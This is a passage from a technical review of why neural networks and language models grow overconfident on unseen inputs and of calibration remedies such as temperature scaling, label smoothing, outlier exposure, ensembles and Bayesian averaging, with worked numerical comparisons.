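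The model reached this baseline early and stayed there for a while. It then began to learn facts about individuals, and its loss on new biographies of people from the training set fell. At about the same time, its loss on 16,000 people who were not in the training set rose above the baseline. Its answers about them were confident and mostly wrong, so it did worse on these facts than a uniform guess over the possible values.

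This result is the closest match in language models to what Nanda described. During the plateau, training rewarded a flat output on names the model could not yet connect to any facts, and the model produced one. As the model learned the facts, it became confident and right about the people in its training data, so training no longer rewarded a flat output. The model then stopped producing one for unfamiliar names.

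The experiment also shows that fresh text gives only limited protection against overfitting. The biographies kept changing, but their facts recurred, and a model can overfit to facts even if it never sees the same passage twice.

Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually increasing the number of people during training made no significant difference to overconfidence. It should have helped, because training penalises a confident guess about each new person. The result counts against a simple version of the idea that exposure to obscure names is enough to teach caution, although the researchers call their study of hallucinations preliminary.

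The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data. Its top probability was lower on average and its output more spread out. The researchers suggest that this difference would shrink if the network stored more names in the same number of hidden units, because the stored names would lie closer together. This is the same kind of interference as in the linear memory described earlier.

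They plot the held-out loss but print no values, so the size of the excess is uncertain. A uniform guess over the possible values is also a stricter baseline than a uniform guess over the model's whole vocabulary, which has a loss of 10.4 nats per token when the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Many names and dates consist of several tokens. The experiment shows that the loss exceeded the baseline for possible values, but does not establish that it exceeded the one for the whole vocabulary.

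Overconfidence also made it harder to teach the model about new people. When the researchers continued training only on new people, the model lost much of its accuracy on the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. A confidently wrong output produces a larger gradient than a flat one, so the first updates mainly undo the false confidence, and they change weights that also store other facts. Mixing in some of the original biographies made the final drop in accuracy smaller but did not prevent the early one.

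In a separate test, they continued training the model on people who had appeared only rarely in the original data. Accuracy on these people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, and the model did not forget other facts as rapidly. In the experiments with new people, the attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network without attention reproduced the main results. These findings suggest that most of the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, where transformers are thought to store facts.

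### Fine-tuning on questions a model cannot answer

Developers usually follow pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the responses they want. Some of these examples involve facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that these unfamiliar examples influence how the model answers other questions about facts it hasn't learned, and that its wrong answers tend to resemble the responses in those examples.

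If those examples contain confident biographies of obscure people, the model can learn to answer questions about obscure names with confident biographies, even though it cannot derive the details from anything it has stored. If the developers replace these responses with "I don't know", it can learn to give that response instead. This resembles how Kang and colleagues' image networks fell back to abstaining.

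Such training provides the signal that a memorising classifier lacks, as long as the examples remain unfamiliar to the model. A model that trains on them for many epochs could memorise which names should get an "I don't know".

### Calibrated models and false statements

A model with well-spread probabilities can still produce false statements. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Its loss is ln 365 = 5.9 nats, the best possible without further information. But if a program completes a sentence by sampling a date from this distribution, the sentence is wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader sees only the sampled date, not the distribution.

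*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) develops this into a formal argument that models which predict text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. It uses "hallucination" for plausible but false text, whereas Zucchet and colleagues use the word for confident predictions that raise the loss above that of a model without knowledge. A model can produce plausible but false text without making such predictions.

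A model can avoid such statements by declining to answer, but most tests discourage that. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after pretraining because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), widely used benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for stated uncertainty.

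Under such a scheme, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and answering scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points sets the threshold at t.

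Right-or-wrong marking and accuracy both ignore confidence, whereas cross-entropy loss already penalises false confidence without a separate penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain responses. They argue that more hallucination tests would have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

Their argument about tests explains why a model might answer when it could have abstained, but not why the model in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment was overconfident. That model was trained only to predict the next token, with no reward for guessing, and memorising facts was still enough to raise its loss on unseen people.

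### Repeated text

Developers have more computing power than new text to use it on. According to Kim and colleagues, the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while web text grows by about 3%. Training for several epochs is an obvious response, but after the first epoch the model has already seen the text, so the training loss no longer measures performance on unseen text.

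*q0* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for up to about four passes, after which its value declines. Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 300 million parameters improved with more epochs at first, but then its held-out loss rose while its training loss kept falling. Larger models did not solve the problem, and the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, though the researchers note that its unusually wide and shallow design may have contributed.

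Much stronger weight decay made the losses fall steadily with model size. The best values ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. The lowest loss with the usual weight decay was 3.75 nats per token. With tuned weight decay, the estimated limit for arbitrarily large models was 3.43. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several models, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that the part of the loss an ensemble can remove shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models.

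The improvement from 3.75 to 3.43 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token rises by about 38%. Kim and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from lower confidence. Better predictions could account for much of it.

These losses are far below both general baselines. The loss at the best number of epochs, 3.75 nats, is about half that of a model using only token frequencies and about a third that of a uniform guess over a typical vocabulary. Further repetition raises the loss, but none of the results Kim and colleagues report suggests that it exceeds that of a uniform guess.

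It would be difficult for an overfitted language model to do worse than a uniform guess on held-out text. Suppose a model with GPT-2's vocabulary always gives 99% to one token and spreads the rest evenly. Each wrong prediction has a loss of 15.4 nats, so the model would have to be wrong on about 70% of tokens for its average loss to be as high as the uniform guess's. At a confidence of 99.9999%, it would have to be wrong on about 44%. Held-out text shares its grammar and common phrases with the training text, so even an overfitted model gets many tokens right, unlike the memorising network on modular addition.

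### Rising loss and better answers

A language model's held-out loss can rise while its answers improve. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise during training, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

The researchers compared the loss on the right option with the average loss on the wrong ones. Both rose once the model began to overfit, but the loss on the wrong options rose more. If the loss on the right option goes from 3.0 to 4.0 nats and the loss on a wrong one from 3.2 to 4.5, the model gives both a lower probability than before, but the gap between them widens from 0.2 to 0.5. The model's score does not fall, because it depends only on which option has the lower loss. Soudry and colleagues had seen a similar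 pattern in an image classifier.

Ni and colleagues suggest that repeated training makes the model overconfident about some stretches of text, so its mistakes there produce a very high loss. They consider this explanation plausible but did not test it separately. It fits the earlier account of logit growth, since larger logits would also widen the gaps between options.

The benefit does not last indefinitely. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps and accuracy on two tests began to fall after about 30,000. In Ni and colleagues' own experiments, models with up to 8 billion parameters did worse on the tests than smaller ones after 96 epochs on a billion tokens. Models therefore seem to become overconfident before they get worse at ranking the answers.

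Kim and colleagues found that models with lower validation loss also made fewer mistakes on standard tests. This is compatible with the results of Ni and colleagues, who followed a single model as it overfitted, because Kim and colleagues compared separately tuned models at the end of training. A method that improves a model's predictions can lower both its loss and its error rate, while further training of one model can raise its loss mainly by increasing its confidence. A change in loss alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model's answers have improved.

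Changing the text at each repetition delays overfitting. Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, so they see a different version of each passage in every epoch. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model trained for 480 epochs on a billion tokens reached 56% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 41% for an ordinary language model. The diffusion models eventually overfitted too, and did so earlier if they were larger or had less text.

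The two papers disagree about the cause. Ni and colleagues hid some of an ordinary language model's input tokens, which helped but left it well behind the diffusion model. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* found almost no difference between a diffusion model and a model with the same kind of partly hidden input but an ordinary next-token loss. If the second result holds more generally, most of the benefit comes from the changing input. Hiding different tokens each time makes a passage harder to memorise, so the model's confident guesses can still be wrong during training.

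## Methods that produce a flatter output, and what they cost

A language model training on ordinary text has many chances to make confident mistakes, and it learns from them to spread its probability. A memorising classifier gets no such correction, so its developers have to lower its confidence in other ways. They can rescale its outputs after training, penalise confidence during training, train it on extra inputs with flat targets, or average several networks. All of these can reduce the held-out loss, but some also lower the network's confidence in the answers it has memorised.

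### One temperature for every input

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature T above 1 flattens the output, which approaches uniform as T grows. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T after training by minimising cross-entropy loss on labelled held-out data, with the network's weights fixed.

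Guo and colleagues popularised the method for neural networks. On CIFAR-100, it cut a 110-layer network's test loss from 1.50 to 1.04 nats and its calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while the error rate stayed at 27.8%. Finding the best temperature took a fraction of a second. In one run they tracked, the best temperature rose during training, as expected if the logits keep growing.

A network that has only memorised is an extreme case, because its best temperature is infinite if its held-out logits carry no information about the correct class. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the loss is convex in 1/T, so it is lowest where its slope is zero. By the derivative for logit scale given earlier, the slope at 1/T = 0 is the average of $\bar z - z_y$ over the held-out examples, which is zero for such logits. At infinite temperature the held-out loss is exactly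 ln K, but the output on every training pair is uniform too.

The linear memory from earlier sections needs a high temperature to flatten its output. At a stored logit of 23, its logits on unseen pairs have a standard deviation of about 5.9. A temperature of 46 reduces the held-out loss from between 15 and 16 nats to 4.74, but it also lowers the probability of the correct answer on a training pair from almost 100% to 1.5%. The network still ranks that answer first, so the change doesn't affect anyone who uses only the top class.

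If the developers instead fit one temperature to the whole addition table, training and held-out pairs together, the best value is about 5.5. The correct answer then gets a probability of 36% on training pairs, the held-out loss is 5.3 nats, and the average loss over the table is 4.0 nats. A network that gave the correct answer a probability of nearly 100% on training pairs and produced a uniform output on held-out pairs would have an average loss of 3.3 nats.

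In the hand-worked kernel predictor, the correct answer on a held-out pair always has one of the lowest logits. Held-out loss therefore rises as 1/T increases from 0, so an infinite temperature is again the best that the method allows. Multiplying the logits by a large negative number would reduce held-out loss to about 4.0 nats, because it would favour the 56 or so classes with the lowest logit. It would also reverse the ranking on the training pairs.

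### More flexible rescaling

Scaling by a single number treats every input the same way, so an obvious extension is a richer transformation. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces the logits z with Wz + b for a fitted matrix W and vector b. With 100 classes, this required fitting 10,100 numbers on 5,000 validation images. The transformation overfitted, raising the error rate from 27.8% to 38.8% and the test loss to 2.56 nats.

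Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only transformation linear in the logits that never changes the top class. They cite 2025 work by Berta and colleagues showing that carefully regularised matrix scaling competes with temperature scaling, and that the best transformation is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases. They consider it still an open question why scaling by a single number works so well in practice.

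One nonlinear option is a second network that sets a temperature for each input. In principle, it could leave the outputs for training pairs unchanged and flatten the rest. But if its developers fitted it only on held-out pairs, nothing would push it towards a low temperature for any input. They would have to include training pairs as well, and the second network would have to learn to tell the two groups apart, which with a random split means storing a list of the training pairs.

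Language models also use temperature scaling, mostly as a setting that users adjust to make the text more or less varied. The temperature applies to one token at a time, and a flatter distribution at each step doesn't guarantee more varied text. In a two-token example by Mattei and Loureiro, one first token leads to a nearly even choice for the second, and the other leads to a nearly certain one. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the entropy of the pair slightly, from 1.077 to 1.067 nats, because the first token is less often the one that leads to the nearly even choice.

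### Penalising confidence on training examples

Label smoothing changes the training targets. Instead of giving the correct class a target of 1, it takes away a share ε and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The loss becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\ln q_y - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_c \ln q_c.$$

The ideal output now gives each wrong class a probability of ε/K, so the best gap between the correct logit and the others is finite:

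$$\ln\Big(1 + \frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

With 113 classes and label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the gap between the correct class's logit and each of the others is 6.9, and the correct class gets 90% of the probability. Without smoothing, weight decay under AdamW allows a gap of about 23.

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, compared label smoothing with a direct penalty on low entropy,

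$$-\ln q_y - \beta H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c,$$

where β sets the strength. If all the wrong classes have the same logit, setting the derivative to zero gives a best gap of $1/(\beta q_y)$. For β = 0.1 and 113 classes, this is a gap of 10 and a probability of 99.5%. For β = 1, it is a gap of 3.7 and a probability of only 27%.

Pereyra and colleagues point out that label smoothing and the entropy penalty use the same divergence in opposite directions. Label smoothing in effect penalises the divergence from the uniform distribution to the output, which is also the excess held-out loss of a network without information. The entropy penalty uses the reverse divergence, which cannot exceed ln K, so it penalises extreme confidence less strongly.

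The gains in their experiments were small. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a test error of 7.04%. Adding label smoothing lowered it to 6.89%, and adding the entropy penalty instead lowered it to 6.77%. When they also trained on altered copies of the images, the entropy penalty did not help. On a word-prediction task, the penalty lowered the test loss from 4.36 to 4.31 nats per word. Developers have to tune each method's strength, and the best values for the entropy penalty ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in translation.

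Label smoothing and the entropy penalty apply only to training examples. With either one, ever-larger logits no longer keep lowering the training loss, and outputs on unseen inputs also become flatter because the same weights produce them. But neither penalty trains the network to treat unseen inputs differently. For example, the 8,939 extra units in the hand-built network are inactive on every training pair, so neither penalty would change their wrong answers.

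To bring the linear memory's held-out loss within 0.01 nats of chance through logit scale alone, label smoothing would have to spread 99.4% of each label over all the classes, and the network would then give its memorised answers a probability of only 1.5%. A very high temperature has essentially the same effect.

### Extra inputs with flat targets

In Nanda's explanation, nothing in training rewards a uniform output on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add such a reward. They train on a second collection of inputs that belong to none of the classes, and minimise

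$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[-\ln q_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{extra}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ln q_c(x')\Big].$$

The new term is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which is also the expected loss of a network whose output is unrelated to the correct class. Each update on an extra input lowers the logits of classes that have more than an equal share of the predicted probability.

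For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the extra inputs came from a collection of 80 million small photographs from the web, with the CIFAR images removed. The researchers first trained an ordinary network, then trained it for ten more epochs with outlier exposure at λ = 0.5. They tested it on noise, textures, house numbers and other kinds of image found in neither collection. The network flagged an image as unfamiliar if its confidence fell below a threshold. At a threshold high enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the ordinary network also wrongly flagged 34.9% of normal test images, compared with 9.5% after outlier exposure. For CIFAR-100, the share fell from 62.7% to 38.5%.

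These figures measure how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. A network could score well on them without its output being close to uniform on either kind.

In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) used the same extra term, which they called entropic open-set loss, and they did measure flatness. They trained a small network to classify MNIST digits, with handwritten Latin letters as the extra inputs, and tested it on characters from Devanagari, a script used for Hindi.

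| Training method | Entropy on digits | Entropy on Devanagari | Feature length on digits | Feature length on Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.015 | 0.318 | 94.9 | 32.3 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 0.050 | 1.984 | 50.1 | 1.5 |

If the entropies are in nats, the maximum for ten classes is 2.30. The network's output became selectively flat, nearly uniform on Devanagari, a script that was in neither part of its training data, but still confident on digits. The ordinary network's feature vectors were already shorter on Devanagari than on digits, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but they were far too long to produce a flat output.

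Dhamija and colleagues also tried pushing the features towards zero directly. Their objectosphere loss adds a penalty on the squared length of the features for the extra inputs, and on known-class features shorter than a chosen minimum. It raised the entropy on Devanagari slightly, to 2.03, but required two more settings.

### The choice of extra inputs

The main difficulty with these methods is finding the right extra inputs. In the Devanagari experiment, letters worked well because they resemble digits. A network trained with letters also gave flatter outputs on photographs, but one trained with photographs did not give flatter outputs on letters.

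The entropic open-set loss can do harm. Dhamija and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10, with half of the CIFAR-100 categories as extra inputs. They set the confidence threshold so that 1% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar, then measured the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network both classified correctly and accepted. When the unfamiliar images came from the other half of CIFAR-100, this share rose from 23.4% with ordinary training to 35.0% with the entropic loss. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, it fell from 46.0% to 42.8%.

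The variety of the extra images matters more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 images from the web collection worked almost as well as the larger set they had used. But when they used CIFAR-10 images as the extra inputs for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved. Training images with added noise also failed, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random photographs are not very informative on a dataset of manufacturing images, and that the method works poorly when anomalies are subtle or normal data are very diverse.

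Held-out sums are hard to detect as anomalies because they have the same form as the training sums. If the developers of the addition network used malformed inputs as the extra examples, such as an equals sign in place of a number, the network could recognise them easily and remain confident about every well-formed pair. The extra inputs would therefore have to be sums that are missing from the training set. Flat targets on these sums would penalise partial matches, so they might favour the precise matching units of the hand-built network, which also give flat outputs on all other unseen pairs, but the network might instead memorise the extra pairs.

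Either way, training would later penalise the network for learning to add, as well as for memorised guesses. A sum outside the training set still has a correct answer, but a flat target gives that answer the same probability as any other. If the network had learned to add and gave the correct sum a logit 10 above the rest, its loss on each extra pair would be 9.9 nats, compared with 4.73 for a flat output. Image classifiers avoid this conflict because, for example, a photograph of a house number belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

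### A guarantee far from the data

Outlier exposure gives no guarantee for inputs unlike any in the extra collection, where a ReLU network can still become arbitrarily confident. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, get around this by changing the final formula. They estimate how common an input is among the training data, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and among the extra images, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and mix the classifier's output with a uniform one:

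$$q_c(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\tilde q_c(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the ordinary softmax output. Each of the two estimates is a sum of 100 Gaussian curves, and the curves for the extra images are wider, so $p_{\text{in}}$ vanishes faster than $p_{\text{out}}$ far from the training data. The output there approaches uniform however large the classifier's logits are. Meinke and Hein prove this and calculate a distance beyond which no class can get a probability above (1 + δ)/K, for any δ above zero. The mixing never changes which class has the highest probability.

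They tested several methods by searching for inputs that made them fail. Starting from each of 200 images of random noise, they looked for the nearby input that made the network most confident, staying within a region where their own formula limits every class in a ten-class problem to 11%. A method failed if the network became more confident than it was on a typical test image. Outlier exposure and an ensemble of five networks both failed from all 200 starting points on all five datasets. A method that runs the same kind of search during training failed from at most 3.5% of starting points, but it offers no guarantee.

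The new method and outlier exposure performed about equally well on ordinary unfamiliar images, where nobody had searched for a failure. Meinke and Hein say their method loses no accuracy. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network, but the gap was larger on CIFAR-100, at 25.9% compared with 23.3%.

The guarantee applies to inputs far from the training data, so it doesn't help with held-out sums, which lie among the training pairs. A hundred wide curves would give training and held-out pairs about the same density. One narrow curve for each of the 3,830 training pairs would separate them, but this again amounts to storing the list.

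### Averaging networks that disagree

Several networks that memorise the same training pairs give the same answers on those pairs but may give different answers on unseen ones. If they do, averaging their probabilities spreads out the output on unseen pairs and keeps it confident on training pairs. This requires no extra data and no component that detects unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose five networks each give 99% to a different answer on an unseen pair. Averaging their outputs gives each of these five answers about 20% and leaves about 1% for the other 108 to share. The output looks much less confident, but the correct answer is usually among the 108, so the loss barely changes. In the table, each network's top answer is assumed to be random and independent of the others'.

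| Networks averaged | Average held-out loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 8.3 |
| 113 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 |

Because the negative logarithm is convex, the loss of the averaged output is never higher than the mean loss of its members. How much lower it is depends on how the members spread their probability. If each network's logits on unseen pairs are independent normal draws with a standard deviation of 5.9, as in the linear memory, averaging five networks lowers the loss from between 15 and 16 nats to about 9.5. The loss falls because only one of the five has to give the correct class a moderate logit.

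Averaging helps only if the models' errors are independent. The hand-worked kernel predictor has no random component, so five copies would make identical mistakes and averaging them would leave the loss at 12.3 nats. Networks with different random starting weights presumably make partly independent errors, because each adds its own interference but all share the partial matches in the training data.

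*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training five networks by default and averaging their probabilities. In its experiments, random starting weights and a random order of examples made the networks differ enough, and giving each network its own random sample of the data made the results worse. Training and running five networks takes five times as much compute as one, although the training can happen in parallel.

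In Meinke and Hein's ordinary tests, using an ensemble didn't consistently improve the detection of unfamiliar images. They measured how often a network was less confident about an image of a house number than about a normal test image. An ensemble of five scored higher than a single network on CIFAR-100 (83.2% compared with 78.8%) but lower on CIFAR-10 (90.3% compared with 95.8%). The ensemble's members were also trained on images slightly altered to raise the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The evidence for ensembles is stronger on familiar data, where they improved Kim and colleagues' language models.

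### Averaging over uncertain weights

A Bayesian treatment averages over many settings of the weights that are plausible given the training data, rather than over a few separately trained networks. With two classes and an approximately normal distribution for the logit, a standard approximation gives the average probability as

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

where m is the mean of the logit, v is its variance and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a}). If the mean is 15 and the standard deviation is 1, the probability stays above 99.999%. If the standard deviation is also 15, the probability falls to 83%. At chance accuracy, this lowers the expected loss from 7.5 nats to 0.98, compared with 0.69 for a uniform guess. The method is therefore selective if the weights leave more doubt about unseen inputs than about training ones.

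Computing the full distribution over weights takes a lot of computation and memory. For the addition transformer, a table of how all 226,000 weights vary together would have about 51 billion entries. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The addition transformer has about 14,500 weights in that layer, so the table would have about 209 million entries.

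The Laplace approximation, a common version of this method, estimates uncertainty from the curvature of the loss. This is a particular problem when a network has memorised all its training data. A training example with probability q on the correct class contributes curvature in proportion to q(1 − q), which is about one millionth when q is 99.9999%, so a memorised example barely reduces the estimated uncertainty about the weights. If the features of training and held-out sums have similar lengths, the estimated uncertainty will be similar for both, and the method will lower confidence on both.

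### The trade-off in the linear memory

We can compare these methods directly by applying them to the same linear memory, except for those whose effect depends on the extra inputs or on the features of a real network.

| Method | Probability of the correct answer on training pairs | Held-out loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.999999% | 15 to 16 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.5% | about 7.5 |
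| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 90% | about 6.2 |
| Temperature fitted to the whole table | 36% | 5.3 |
| Temperature fitted to held-out pairs | 0.9% | 4.7 |
| Averaging the probabilities of 5 memories | 99.999999% | about 9.5 |
| Averaging the logits of 5 memories | 99.999999% | about 7.7 |
| Averaging the logits of 100 memories | 99.999999% | 4.9 |

The penalties and the temperatures only change the scale of the logits, so they flatten the output on unseen pairs by reducing confidence on training pairs. Averaging the memories' logits avoids this trade-off because the stored answers keep their full strength while the independent interference shrinks with the square root of the number of memories. Averaging 100 memories of 512 dimensions gives the same result as building a single memory with 100 times as many dimensions, or 51,200. Flattening the output on unseen pairs without losing confidence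 on training pairs therefore takes extra capacity here, which requires more computing power.
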